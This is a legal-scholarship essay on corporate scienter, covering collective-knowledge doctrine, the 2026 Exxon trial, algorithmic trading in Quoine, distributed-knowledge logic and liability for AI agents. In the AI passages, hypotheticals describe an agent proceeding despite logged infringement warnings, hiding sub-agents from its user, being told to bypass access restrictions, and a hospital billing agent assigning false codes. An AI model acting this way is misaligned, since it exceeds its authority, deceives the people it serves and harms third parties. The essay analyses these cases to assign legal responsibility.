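Because of the unappealed ruling, *Jackson* is a smaller defeat for collective scienter than it first appears. The requirement of a link is still hard to meet, because outsiders rarely know who drafted or reviewed a company's announcement, and they can't demand the drafts while discovery is stayed.

The rules in these three securities cases would probably treat people at the pump company as follows:

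| Whose state of mind | *Southland* | *Omnicare* | *Jackson* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A press officer who knows that his announcement is false | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| An engineer who knowingly gives him a false summary to publish | Counts | Counts | Probably counts |
| A senior head of testing who has no part in the announcement, but knows that it is false and lets it stand | Does not count | Counts | Probably does not count |
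| An engineer who files the true results and has no part in the announcement | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |

### Circuits without a settled rule

In its 2014 survey, the Sixth Circuit found that only the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits had adopted the respondeat superior approach, and it thought the Eleventh had done so by implication. It placed the Second, Seventh and Ninth Circuits somewhere between *Southland* and *Bridgestone*. The Second has since moved closer to *Southland* in *Jackson*. The Seventh will infer that an unnamed official had the required intent, but it hasn't accepted combining several people's knowledge to establish that intent. The Ninth has neither adopted collective scienter nor ruled it out.

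The survey reported no position for the First, Third, Fourth, Eighth, Tenth or D.C. Circuits, though two of them had expressed doubts in other areas of law. The D.C. Circuit said it was "dubious" about collective intent in a 2009 case against Philip Morris, the tobacco company, and the Fourth Circuit criticized pooled knowledge in a 2003 False Claims Act case. The D.C. Circuit cited both decisions in the SAIC case. Neither decision settles the question for investor suits.

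### The Exxon trial

*Southland* concerned a complaint, but in 2026 a judge in Dallas instructed a jury to apply its rule in *Ramirez v. Exxon Mobil Corporation*. A Pennsylvania pension fund had started the case in 2016, and about $3 billion was at stake, according to Paul, Weiss (2026), one of Exxon's law firms.

The class consisted of investors who had bought Exxon shares between 24 February and 28 October 2016. They sued the company and three former executives: Rex Tillerson, the chief executive, Andrew Swiger, the principal financial officer, and David Rosenthal, the controller. Mondaq's *Jury Returns Complete Defense Verdict for Exxon and Its Officers* describes the three disclosures at issue, all from the annual report for 2015:

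- Exxon classed the bitumen at Kearl, its oil sands operation in Alberta, as "proved reserves", which a company must be able to recover economically at current prices.
- It published average production prices and average production costs for Kearl.
- It reported that its Rocky Mountain gas assets were not impaired, meaning that it did not need to write down their value.

Falling energy prices had led Exxon's competitors to write off more than $200 billion. The investors alleged that Kearl had been losing money for three months by the end of 2015, and that Exxon hid its problems to protect its AAA credit rating and complete a bond sale. In October 2016 the company announced that some of its reserves might no longer qualify as proved, and its shares fell about 2.5 percent shortly afterwards. Exxon later took a charge of about $2 billion, largely for the Rocky Mountain assets, and removed all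 of Kearl's proved reserves from its books.

The trial before Judge Ed Kinkeade lasted 14 days. Tillerson testified that senior management never pressured employees to make the company's holdings look more profitable than they were, according to Law360's *Ramirez v. Exxon Mobil Corporation et al*. Partway through the trial, Exxon asked the judge for judgment in its favour. The jury deliberated for less than four hours and found unanimously for Exxon and all three executives on 14 May 2026.

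Kinkeade had instructed the jurors to look at the state of mind of the official who made, issued, ordered or approved the statement, or who furnished information or language for it. This list matches the one in *Southland* nearly word for word. He added that Exxon could have the required state of mind only if it was "possessed by a single corporate official", and that the jurors could not aggregate it from the collective knowledge of officers and employees. That wording closely follows a passage Garwood had quoted from a 1988 decision in a suit against Standard & Poor's.

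The jurors may never have had to use the instruction, though Mondaq treats it as particularly important to the outcome. Bloomberg Law's *ExxonMobil Wins at Securities Trial Over Downturn Accounting* (2026) reports that the jurors found, in their written answers, that the investors had failed to prove misrepresentations, and Reuters (2026) describes the verdict sheet similarly. If the jurors decided that the disclosures were not misleading, nobody's state of mind mattered, and Exxon would have won under any version of collective scienter. If each answer instead covered the claim as a whole, we can't tell whether the investors lost on falsity, scienter or something else.

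Exxon's lawyers centred their defence on state of mind. *Three Firms. One Trial Team. $3 Billion on the Line* (Todd, 2026) quotes their lead trial lawyer, Tom Melsheimer, as saying that the case "was going to be won on intent and state of mind". The defence relied on company witnesses with a combined 386 years at Exxon, who testified that they had tried to follow the rules. It also obtained an instruction on hindsight, and Melsheimer used the word "hindsight" nearly 20 times in his closing. This is some evidence that the jurors thought about honesty. But it comes from the winning side, and testimony about careful work could just as easily have persuaded them that the figures were right.

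The investors also probably did not need to combine anyone's knowledge, since they had accused three senior executives of fraud by name. The verdict is no evidence of how jurors would decide a case in which everyone behind a false statement honestly believed it but other employees' combined knowledge showed it was false. However, a judge in the Fifth Circuit has now presented the single-official requirement to a jury in plain terms.

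Kinkeade later denied the investors' motion for a new trial, according to King & Spalding, Melsheimer's firm, which mentions no appeal. An appeal against the instruction would be unlikely to succeed. A Fifth Circuit panel would ordinarily have to follow *Southland*, and even if the instruction was wrong, a finding that Exxon misrepresented nothing would make the error harmless. SAIC, by contrast, won its new trial because its jury had found against it and might have relied on the pooling instruction.

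### When programs make the deal

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal decided whose knowledge counts when two computer programs trade with no person watching. The case was a contract dispute with no allegation of fraud, but the outcome depended on what one side knew.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through a program. In April 2017 an oversight by Quoine stopped its software from posting prices, which left almost no orders in the market between ether and bitcoin. The exchange's software then began closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money, buying ether for them from B2C2 at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

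Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had written the price into the program as a fallback for when market data ran short. Quoine argued that the customers had traded by mistake and that the law should not hold them to the bargain. Under Singapore law, that argument depended partly on whether B2C2 knew of the mistake, or in some circumstances ought to have known. Nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades as they happened.

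The majority therefore looked to the programmer's knowledge, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They found that he did not, and B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, that trader would have recognised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

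The majority's approach works because B2C2's program was deterministic. It followed steps that Boonen had fixed in advance and always produced the same output from the same input. If anyone at B2C2 considered a price of 10 bitcoin, it was Boonen when he typed it in. The trial judge had limited his reasoning to software of this kind and left for later cases any programs that might be said to have minds of their own.

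A language model's developers train it on large amounts of text and feedback rather than writing its sentences in advance, and they often can't predict what it will write. Even if an operator runs the model so that the same input gives the same output, no person chose that output, so there may be nobody whose knowledge corresponds to Boonen's. *Quoine* also involved a single programmer who understood his own program. The court did not have to decide what B2C2 would have known if two engineers had each written half of the program and neither had understood how the halves would behave together.

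## Legal scholarship on where intent is located

Erickson argues that the strictest version of the respondeat superior approach, under which courts look only at the person who made a false statement, lets a company protect itself by using spokespeople who know nothing about the business. For example, a press officer who never sees a test result can announce in good faith that every pump passed. If the announcement is false, the company still benefits from it without anyone having lied.

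The same rule gives managers a reason to stop bad news from spreading. Erickson cites a model by the legal economist Steven Shavell, in which a party that is liable only for what it actually knows has an incentive not to find out. Simon writes in *Wrongs of Ignorance and Ambiguity* that people, especially lawyers, have limited their responsibility by avoiding knowledge in scandals from Watergate to Enron. A court may treat someone who deliberately avoids the truth as reckless, so the argument for combining knowledge is strongest when the spokesperson does not know that anyone is keeping information from him.

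The courts' actual rules are harder to evade than a speaker-only rule. Even under *Southland*, a company would have to keep the truth from everyone who approved or contributed to a statement. Erickson considers this an improvement but thinks it still rewards companies for scattering information.

### Errors that nobody could prevent

The main argument against combining employees' knowledge is that it makes companies pay for errors they have little power to prevent. Erickson argues that nobody can know in advance whether employees across a company hold pieces of information that would together contradict a public statement, as the three regional managers did when each knew about one lost customer. On this view, making the company pay doesn't deter such errors and only makes speaking to investors riskier, so companies disclose less.

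Some defenders of collective scienter would use it only to get a complaint past a motion to dismiss. Erickson replies that so few cases reach trial that a loose rule for complaints is arguably as bad as a loose rule for verdicts. SIFMA, a trade association for the securities industry, made a related objection in the appeal of *Teamsters Local 445 v. Dynex Capital*. In a brief joined by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, it argued that collective scienter "would improperly resurrect corporate negligence liability". SIFMA had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the usual account of agency law supports its argument. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the case law that the law firm Cooley quotes, has much the same rule as *Southland* for cases where one agent speaks in good faith and another knows the truth.

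Erickson's claim that companies can't prevent these errors is too broad. A sales department can add up its cancellations every week, and the pump company only had to ask its engineer. The argument works best for facts that look trivial separately and that nobody would think to compare.

Both arguments can be right, because one concerns a company where somebody arranged for the speaker to be ignorant and the other concerns a company where nobody did. A rule that only adds up what employees know does not distinguish between them.

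### Managers, common knowledge and culture

*The Locus of Corporate Scienter* (Abril and Olazábal, 2006) proposed the rule that the Sixth Circuit largely adopted in *Omnicare*. Under this rule, the state of mind of anyone who helped make a statement counts, whatever their rank. That includes an outside publicist who drafts a press release and a junior accountant who supplies a figure, but not the "proverbial janitor", who has no link to the statement. Executives therefore can't protect the company by ordering a statement and having someone uninformed deliver it.

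The rule also covers senior managers who stay silent. In one of Abril and Olazábal's examples, a chief executive tells reporters that a new car will be the safest in its class. She doesn't know that it has failed several safety tests, but engineers have raised serious concerns with other top executives. The company's shares rise that afternoon, then fall well below their original price months later when the company postpones the launch. Abril and Olazábal would count the silent executives' knowledge as the company's, because those executives should have had the statement corrected. Their duty was only to raise the matter internally, so their silence would not make them personally liable.

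This is a fairly good answer to the problem of the ignorant spokesperson, because an executive who hears a false claim and lets it stand has made a choice about that particular claim. Erickson objects that a large company makes too many public statements for its managers to check, and that the term "high managerial agent" could cover anyone who supervises staff. A Missouri court once applied it to a "lead staff person". The objection about the definition is serious, but the one about volume seems less so, because a manager can't tolerate a statement she has never heard of.

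Abril and Olazábal's remaining category, which the Sixth Circuit left out, is the corporation itself. Here they would ask whether a reasonable corporation of similar size would have had scienter in the circumstances. One source of evidence is the company's known history. In their example, a food company dismisses reports that its baby food made infants ill, although a problem at one of its plants had led to a recall of 300,000 jars some years earlier. The recall is weak evidence of fraud because it gave the company a reason to investigate but doesn't show that anyone knew about the new problem.

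Common knowledge among the staff is better evidence. Abril and Olazábal imagine a satellite radio company that praises the sound quality of a new product. Its engineers joke about the claim, and two department heads warn customer service to expect complaints. Each of these employees knows that the claim is false, not just a fragment of the truth. With so many people aware of this, somebody who worked on the press release probably knew too, and a court could infer that there was an anonymous fraudster. But if nobody behind the release knew, the company would have scienter because of employees with no link to the statement. Abril and Olazábal's own limit about the janitor would exclude each of those employees individually.

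They would also consider culture, for example when a president ties bonuses to unrealistic sales targets and staff start recording sales before anything has shipped. Australia's criminal code already lets prosecutors prove a company's intent from a culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated, or led to non-compliance". Culture can explain why employees lied and why the company deserves some of the blame, but it helps much less in the pump case, where nobody lied. The comparison with a reasonable corporation is also open to SIFMA's objection, because failing to act as a reasonable person would is roughly what negligence means.

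### Choosing who learns what

Erickson herself proposes a theory of structural scienter. Directors and senior managers decide how to organise a company, and those decisions determine who learns what. She wants courts to treat the decisions as evidence of intent, alongside whatever imputation rule they already use. A court would look at what employees have to report, whether they have a workable way to report suspected wrongdoing, who oversees them, and how the company responds to fraud. If these arrangements are bad enough, they could support a strong inference that the company intended to defraud. The company might answer that it had a legitimate business reason for them.

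Good arrangements would count in the company's favour. Erickson models this on the federal sentencing guidelines, which let judges cut a convicted company's fine by up to 95 percent if it had an effective compliance programme. Similarly, if an employee deliberately got around sound controls, a court could decline to treat his intent as the company's.

She tests the idea on an altered version of *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano*, a case about a company whose cold remedy had allegedly caused some users to lose their sense of smell. In the real case, a vice-president named Clarot knew about such reports. In Erickson's version, he is too junior to have any part in press releases or official filings, and he has told nobody above him. Users have sued the company, but conclusive evidence shows that its managers don't know about the lawsuits. The managers still make the same favourable statements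 as in the real case.

The investors would lose under respondeat superior, because nobody behind the statements knew about the problem. They would also lose under the high managerial agent approach, because Clarot isn't senior. Collective scienter would let them win by combining Clarot's knowledge with the managers' statements, regardless of why the managers didn't know about the problem. Erickson thinks the outcome should depend on why they didn't know.

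Suppose Clarot had a personal vendetta, ignored the company's reporting rules and stopped its lawyers from communicating with management. If the company can show that its controls were reasonable and that it punished him when it found out, Erickson would greatly reduce or eliminate the company's liability. Suppose instead that nobody required Clarot to pass on the reports, or that he had no way to do so, and that the legal department was just as cut off from management. The investors could then allege scienter based on the company's structure, even though nobody responsible for the statements had it.

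### Whether a bad structure is an intent to deceive

Whether the company in this last version intended to deceive anyone depends on why its managers organised it as they did. Suppose an executive cut the lawyers off so that her colleagues could keep praising the product in good faith. She didn't know which statements would be false, but she wanted investors to hear them even if they were. It seems fair to call this an intent to deceive, just as someone who digs a pit across a path intends to trap whoever comes along.

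Suppose instead that she knew complaints never reached the people who described the product's safety, and did nothing because fixing this would have been a nuisance. She was reckless about a class of statements, and a court could connect her recklessness to any false statement about the subject of the missing complaints. But if the company had merged two departments to save money and nobody had thought about complaints, its managers were only negligent, which is not enough under *Hochfelder*.

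All three histories could produce the same organisation chart, so the chart alone is weak evidence of intent. Erickson suggests that, in an extreme case, a structure could result only from intention or extreme recklessness. But companies also end up with bad structures through mergers, staff cuts and neglect, and after a scandal almost any gap in the structure looks obvious.

Congress also requires investors to plead scienter for each false statement. Erickson writes in a footnote that her approach does not preclude this, but she doesn't explain how a decision about reporting lines, perhaps made years earlier by people who have since left, supplies the intent behind a particular press release. The best answer is probably that managers who keep a structure after a warning are choosing it again. But then the court has found a reckless individual one level up instead of an intent that belongs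 only to the company. Erickson comes close to accepting this when she suggests that investors could at least plead that the structure reflects the intent of some high-ranking person.

Structural scienter could still make a practical difference. A former employee who can't say what the chief executive had read may be able to describe who reported to whom, and investors can get that description before discovery.

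### Tracing an AI agent's conduct back to people

Mukherjee and Chang apply similar reasoning to AI. Their framework, Operational Agency, uses three features of a system as evidence about the people and companies behind it:

- The system's goals are evidence of intent. Developers may have written them into a reward function, the formula that scores a model's behaviour during training, or left them implicit in the training examples.
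- Its ability to predict outcomes is evidence of what its developers could foresee, especially if it logged warnings.
- Its safety design is evidence of how much care they took, given the cost of a precaution and the harm it would have prevented.

In a fraud case, the goals matter most, because a failure to foresee harm or take care is usually only negligence. Mukherjee and Chang connect the goals to the collective knowledge doctrine and cite *Bank of New England*, although jurors in that case could combine only knowledge, not intent. The analogy isn't really necessary, because particular people write a reward function, and it records what they wanted the system to do. If a developer had rewarded a model for reporting that pumps passed their tests regardless of the results, the reward function would be strong evidence against the developer.

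Mukherjee and Chang's use of prediction is more doubtful. They would count a model's training data as part of what its developer could foresee. Developers train language models on much of the public internet, so this could make them responsible for foreseeing almost anything. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that courts would have to work out the limits.

For systems with several parts, they draw a causal graph. Each person, company and AI agent is a node, and an arrow runs from each node to any node it influenced. Each arrow has a label for the kind of influence and a weight, such as heavy, moderate or light, for how much that influence matters legally. The court sets the weight by considering the same three features.

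They apply the graph to their example of the market report, in which the AI is called CreatorBot and the sub-agents that do the copying are ScraperBots. One arrow runs from the developer to CreatorBot, and Mukherjee and Chang imagine what the plaintiffs might find in discovery:

- The reward function favoured fast data collection and made legal compliance a lower priority.
- The company's own testers had reported that the system kept identifying infringing copying as the most efficient method.
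- The system had logged warnings of probable infringement and then gone ahead.
- The main safeguard was a list of known pirate sites, although a better filter was feasible.
- CreatorBot could launch sub-agents without telling the user.

They give this arrow a heavy weight, as evidence of negligence or even recklessness.

The weight of the arrow from the user to CreatorBot depends on her request. It is light if she innocently asks about the renewable energy market, particularly because the design hid the sub-agents from her. It is heavy if she tells CreatorBot to act as an "unrestricted archivist" and bypass the access restrictions on a competitor's research portal. The last arrow, from CreatorBot to ScraperBot, adds no blame, because Mukherjee and Chang treat the launch as the predictable result of what the humans put in. The developer alone is therefore responsible if the user was innocent,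 and both may be responsible if she wasn't.

The case against the developer here rests mostly on the imagined documents. A reward function that ranks the law second would count against the developer even without a graph. The graph is more useful for showing that the innocent user's request passed through a system she couldn't see into. It helps less if nobody at the developer had read the logs. Mukherjee and Chang would still count the warnings as constructive knowledge, meaning that the law treats the developer as knowing what it ought to have known. This can establish negligence. To prove fraud, a plaintiff would have to show that leaving the logs unread was itself reckless, and connect that recklessness to a false statement.

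One of Mukherjee and Chang's real cases is closer to the problem of divided knowledge. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car's sensors had detected and tracked the pedestrian, but its software classified the crash as a side collision and made the car pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. One part of the system had information that another part failed to use. A defective design claim, unlike a fraud claim, lets Mukherjee and Chang avoid asking what the car as a whole knew, because it depends on whether a safer design was feasible. They point out that Waymo and Mobileye had designed their vehicles to stop safely after a collision. Their argument that Cruise could have foreseen the harm is weaker, since it relies partly on a recall and an investigation that came after the accident.

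### Whether existing law is enough

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that existing law can deal with AI agents. They say courts infer intent, impute it and sometimes invent it because they need it to allocate blame and manage risk, so legal intent has never simply described someone's inner state. On their view, a court could treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional without deciding whether the agent has a mind. It could then use the ordinary rules of agency and corporate attribution to assign responsibility to the people or companies behind the agent rather than to the agent itself. The law firm Jones Walker reports that Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to do this under a particular legal doctrine.

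Mukherjee and Chang argue that an agent in the legal sense must consent to act for someone else, which software can't do, and that respondeat superior presupposes a guilty human whose intent a court can impute to the company. Courts could relax both requirements, but if a court then imputed an AI agent's "intent" to a company, it could find the company guilty of fraud when no human there knew of the fraud or intended it. That would go further than collective scienter, which starts from what human employees knew.

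Peterson and Nolette (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, expect existing criminal law to fall short. Both are lawyers at Wiley Rein, and Peterson defends companies against government enforcement. The heads of several federal agencies declared in April 2023 that existing legal authorities apply to AI, but Peterson and Nolette question whether those authorities are adequate. In their main example, a struggling hospital has an AI agent bill the government and instructs it to maximise receipts and avoid breaking the law. After several months, the agent determines that the hospital needs more money to survive and starts assigning false billing codes.

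Health care fraud requires someone to act "knowingly and willfully", and no human at the hospital did. The staff were at worst negligent for not catching the errors, so prosecutors have no employee's intent to impute to the hospital. Even if a court were willing to treat the agent as having intent, Peterson and Nolette doubt that anyone could prove it, because how the agent reaches its decisions is mostly opaque.

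Their account has a gap because they write that the agent committed health care fraud, but later that AI does not have intent in the conventional criminal sense. If AI lacks that intent, the agent submitted false bills but nobody committed health care fraud.

Operational Agency would not easily supply the missing intent, because the hospital gave the agent lawful goals. An argument from structure looks more promising. Managers told an agent to maximise receipts and let it bill the government with nobody checking. If they then saw income rise without more patients and chose not to ask why, they may have been reckless. That could be enough for civil liability under the False Claims Act, but probably not for a crime that requires wilful conduct. Peterson and Nolette think jurors' understanding of "knowingly" will change as people get used to AI agents, and expect prosecutors to rely more on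 civil statutes in the meantime.

In *Agentic AI And Securities Law*, Hall (2026) sees the same difficulty in securities cases, because scienter under Rule 10b-5 developed with human defendants in mind. Davis Polk, where he is a partner, quotes him in its summary, *Agentic AI and securities law*, as saying that the regime depends on "pinpointing who decided what, and why". The problem is smaller when a person still approves each disclosure, since a court can ask what that person knew. Hall is concerned with the more serious case, in which an agent acts for long periods without human direction at each step. He wants Congress to act promptly, and Davis Polk quotes him contrasting this with the "trial-and-error enforcement approach we tried with crypto".

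## Formal models of knowledge spread over several parts

Courts that pool employees' knowledge rarely explain exactly what the pool contains, but computer scientists have had a precise definition of pooled knowledge since the 1980s. They needed it for networks in which each machine has its own memory and learns about the others only through messages. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define a group's distributed knowledge as whatever a person would know if she knew everything that each member knows. In a later textbook with Ronald Fagin and Moshe Vardi, they call this imaginary person a "wise man" (quoted in Crescenzi 2023, *Group Knowledge and Individual Introspection*).

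### What the pool contains

In this branch of logic, a person knows a fact if it holds in every situation that she can't rule out. A group can rule out a situation if any of its members can. It therefore has distributed knowledge of a fact if the fact holds in every situation that no member can rule out.

Suppose a valve engineer at the pump company knows that any pump with a certain valve can stop without warning, but doesn't know which pumps have it. A buyer knows that the new pump has that valve, but has no idea that the valve is dangerous. Let p be "the new pump has the valve" and q be "the new pump can stop without warning". The engineer knows "if p then q", the buyer knows p, and there are four situations to consider:

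| Situation | Engineer | Buyer | Pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p true, q true | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| p true, q false | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| p false, q true | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| p false, q false | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The engineer can't conclude that the new pump is dangerous, because it might have a different valve. The buyer can't either, because the valve might be harmless. When they pool what they know, only one situation remains possible, and in it the pump is dangerous.

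*Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2025) compares 12 versions of the definition of distributed knowledge. They differ in what the members of a group can share, whether they speak in turn, and whether one member or all of them must end up knowing a fact. In every version, the group has distributed knowledge of the fact if its members could learn it by sharing what they know, even if they never do.

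*Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (Ågotnes and Wáng, 2016) lists among the axioms of the logic of distributed knowledge that if a group has distributed knowledge of a fact, so does any larger group that includes it. Under a rule that pooled employees' knowledge, a new employee could therefore add to what a company knew but never reduce it, however little the staff talked to each other.

Another axiom is that everything in the pool is true, since nobody in this logic can know something false. That keeps the pool free of contradictions, but real employees also have false beliefs, which can contradict each other when combined. Jennifer Lackey, a philosopher at Northwestern University, gives an example in *When Do Groups Know*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine. A third of a prison's 99 guards have good reason to believe that Alan, and only Alan, is planning an escape. Another third believe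 the same of Bart, and the rest believe it of Chris. All 99 believe that somebody is planning an escape, but for each of the three suspects, 66 guards believe that he isn't. If the majority decides what the group believes, the group believes both that somebody is planning an escape and that nobody is.

A company's files often resemble the guards' beliefs more than the valve example. They may contain one report of failing pumps and a dozen reports of successful tests, and staff may have had no way to tell which was right. A court that later calls the failure report "knowledge" is relying on hindsight.

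Ågotnes and Wáng also point out that distributed knowledge is not always what the members would know after talking to each other, though it is commonly read that way. In the original pump case, take the sentence "some pumps failed, and the press officer doesn't know it". The test engineer knows the first half. The press officer knows the second half, because he knows that nobody has told him of any failures. The whole sentence is therefore distributed knowledge. If the two of them talked, he would learn of the failures and the sentence would become false. Distributed knowledge describes the situation before anyone talked, so a court that pools everything these two employees know gets the press officer's ignorance along with the failures, and his ignorance is the best evidence that the announcement was an honest mistake.

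The standard definition also assumes that everyone reasons perfectly, so the pool includes consequences that no real person would work out. Crescenzi shows that when people reason imperfectly, the pool can also contain too little. Suppose an inspector always gets a message when a batch passes. He gets no message about one batch, but it doesn't occur to him that this means the batch failed. He hasn't ruled out either result, and neither has a colleague who gets no messages, so by the standard definition they have no distributed knowledge of the failure. But if he tells her that he has heard nothing, and she understands how the messages work, she can deduce that the batch failed.

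### The legal approaches as formulas

The following notation makes the courts' rules easier to compare. Let F be the fact that makes a company's statement false, such as that some pumps failed. K(i, F) means that person i knows F, and D(G, F) means that group G has distributed knowledge of F. The speaker is s, and C is everyone who made, approved or contributed to the statement, including the speaker. M is the senior managers who let the statement stand, and G is everyone in the company.

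| Whose knowledge is enough | Formula | Closest example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The speaker's | K(s, F) | The speaker-only rule that Erickson criticises |
| Any contributor's | K(i, F) for some i in C | *Southland* |
| Any contributor's or tolerant senior manager's | K(i, F) for some i in C or M | *Omnicare* |
| Any employee's | K(i, F) for some i in G | *Bridgestone*, read broadly |
| The pool's | D(G, F) | The jury instruction that the D.C. Circuit rejected in the SAIC case |

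Each rule covers every case that the rules above it cover, and some others. The original pump case satisfies only the last two rules, because the test engineer knew about the failures but had no part in the announcement. The valve example satisfies only the last, and so does the case of the three regional managers who each knew about one lost customer.

The anonymous fraudster approach uses the same formula as *Southland*, but lets investors support it without identifying the official who knew. If General Motors announced a million sales that never happened, the evidence would strongly suggest that K(i, F) is true for some i in C, even though it wouldn't establish K(i, F) for any particular official.

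Halpern and Moses distinguish "the group has distributed knowledge" from the higher level "someone knows", and they call the move from the first to the second "fact discovery". Their example is deadlock, in which several programs have stopped because each is waiting for another. Each program has information only about its own wait, so the system has distributed knowledge of the deadlock, but no single program can detect it until an algorithm combines that information. Similarly, a company that never compares its managers' lost customers hasn't carried out fact discovery.

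The formulas cover knowledge but not recklessness, so a speaker who ignored obvious warnings may satisfy none of them and still have scienter. Knowledge also isn't always enough for scienter. In *Omnicare*, the company knew what its head of internal audit knew but still lacked scienter.

### Why aims do not add up

Pooling works for knowledge because facts can't conflict and whatever follows from them is also true. If a group has distributed knowledge of p and of "if p then q", it has distributed knowledge of q. Intentions don't combine this way. Suppose the test engineer aims to keep an accurate record and the press officer aims to get good news into Friday's papers. Together, these aims don't produce an aim to deceive, because both can succeed without misleading anyone, for example if the press officer reads the engineer's file and finds something else to announce.

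The case is harder when two employees' aims can't both succeed unless the public is misled. Suppose the head of testing wants to keep all failure data inside the laboratory until her staff have checked it, while the press officer wants to publish an account of the tests this week. If both succeed, the public will read an account that omits the failures. But people don't intend everything that follows from their intentions. A patient who chooses an operation doesn't aim to be sore afterwards, even though she knows she will be. The two employees don't even foresee the result, because neither knows what the other is planning.

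Aims can also conflict, as when a sales department wants to launch a product now and a safety department wants to wait. Nobody could act on all of these aims, although the wise man can always use everything he learns from the members.

Inferring scienter from D(G, F) alone also raises a problem of causation. Halpern and Moses point out that a machine's actions can depend only on its local information, meaning what it started with and what it has observed since. The same is true of a press officer. If a fact exists only in the company's pooled information, it can't have influenced what he wrote, and it's hard to see how a company could deceive people by means of a fact that didn't affect what it told them. I think this is the best formal argument against the inference.

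The argument doesn't protect a manager who decided what information would reach the press officer, because that decision did affect what he wrote.

### Scoring how easily a company could find out

The difference between having information and knowing it is also a problem for the logic. Halpern and Moses note that if several processors share one memory, and their knowledge is based on its contents, the levels of group knowledge become equivalent, so every processor knows whatever the group has distributed knowledge of. A company with a shared drive resembles this model, but an employee doesn't know what is in a file just because she could open it, and the logic doesn't include the time she would need to find the information.

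Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, builds that effort into a measure of what an organisation knows. The measure applies to a search procedure, such as a program that retrieves documents, has a language model write an answer from them, and then checks the answer:

- Score = 1/(1 + T/τ) × (1 − total error)
- Total error = 1 − (1 − retrieval error) × (1 − generation error) × (1 − verification error)

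T is the time or other resources the search is expected to take, and τ is a reference time that suits the context. The organisation's score for a fact is the best score of any search available to it. The organisation counts as knowing the fact if this score reaches a chosen threshold.

Suppose a search takes 2 seconds, τ is 60 seconds, and the three error rates are 5, 3 and 2 percent. The speed term is 1/(1 + 2/60), or about 0.97. The chance that all three steps go right is 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98, or about 0.90, so the total error is about 10 percent. The score is 0.97 × 0.90, or about 0.87. If staff instead need ten hours to search paper files, with the same error rates, the speed term falls to 1/601 and the score to about 0.0015. With a threshold of 0.7, which Perrier uses in a simulation, the company knows the fact in the first case but not in the second.

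The result depends heavily on τ. A company that spends weeks preparing an annual report has ample time for a ten-hour search, and if τ is one week instead of 60 seconds, the same search scores about 0.85. Perrier suggests that compliance rules and regulators' guidance could imply suitable thresholds, but someone would still have to choose the numbers, and that choice could decide the case.

Perrier's simulation compares two invented companies searching the same 62 documents. LegacyCorp uses a keyword search, while ModernCorp searches by meaning and has GPT-4 check the results. In one task both companies found the right documents without error, but LegacyCorp fell below the threshold because it was slower. It took about 6 simulated seconds and scored 0.63, while ModernCorp took about 2 and scored 0.83. These scores imply a τ of 10 seconds. With a τ of 60 seconds, LegacyCorp would have scored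 about 0.91 and passed. This result is odd because a company that has found a document knows about it, however long the search took. Speed is relevant to whether the company should have run the search.

Perrier distinguishes actual knowledge, where a company ran a sufficiently good search, from constructive knowledge, where such a search was available but the company didn't run it. By itself, a high score for a search that nobody ran suggests only negligence, which isn't enough for fraud under *Hochfelder*.

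The score is more useful as evidence of wilful blindness, which requires someone to avoid confirming a fact that he believes is highly probable. In one of Perrier's examples, a regulator warns a financial firm about transaction patterns that suggest sanctions evasion. A compliance officer could search for them in seconds, but a senior manager tells the team not to run any new checks until the next audit. The high score undermines any excuse that checking was too difficult. But the evidence of intent is the warning and the manager's instruction. Without them, the score would show only that the firm had missed something easy to find.

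Someone also has to think of the question. Perrier's measure starts from a list of legally relevant facts and gauges how easily the company could establish each one. But at the company with three lost customers, perhaps nobody had any reason to put the false sales figure on such a list.

The formula for total error assumes that the three kinds of error are independent, and Perrier recommends using a measured joint error rate when they aren't. The assumption makes little difference in the worked case. The total would be 10 percent if the errors never coincided and 5 percent if they overlapped as much as possible, so the score would stay between 0.87 and 0.92. The bigger problem is that the formula treats verification only as another step that can go wrong. Adding a check therefore lowers the score unless the other error rates fall, even though checks are meant to catch earlier mistakes. How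 many mistakes a check catches depends on whether the checker tends to miss the same things as the writer, and this can't be calculated from separate error rates.

Errors may also be more common for the facts that matter most, because people disguise incriminating documents. Perrier's test documents use euphemisms such as "market harmony" for price fixing, and LegacyCorp's keyword search scored zero on two of the four tasks because it missed the relevant files. An error rate measured on ordinary documents would make such a search look much more accurate than it is.

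### Groups that decide by a procedure

Some philosophers argue that a company can have its own intentions, which would not need to be built from employees' separate aims. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, traces one version of this view to Peter French, who argued that a corporation's organisational chart and decision rules turn individuals' intentions and acts into a corporate decision. Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a more systematic theory of group agents. List defines an agent as something that has states representing how things are, states representing how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. A suitably organised company can meet these conditions.

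The best support for this view is a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma. In *The Epistemology of Groups*, Dunn describes a version in which three workers must decide whether to give up some pay for new safety measures. They will do so only if there is a serious danger, the measures would work, and the loss of pay is bearable. If they vote on each condition separately, each can win a majority even though every worker rejects one of them and so opposes the sacrifice.

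The same procedure could produce a decision to deceive. Suppose the pump company's three directors agree to issue a false denial only if a majority accepts each of these propositions:

| Director | Pumps are failing | A denial would protect the share price | Protecting the price justifies a false denial | Issue a false denial? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
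| C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
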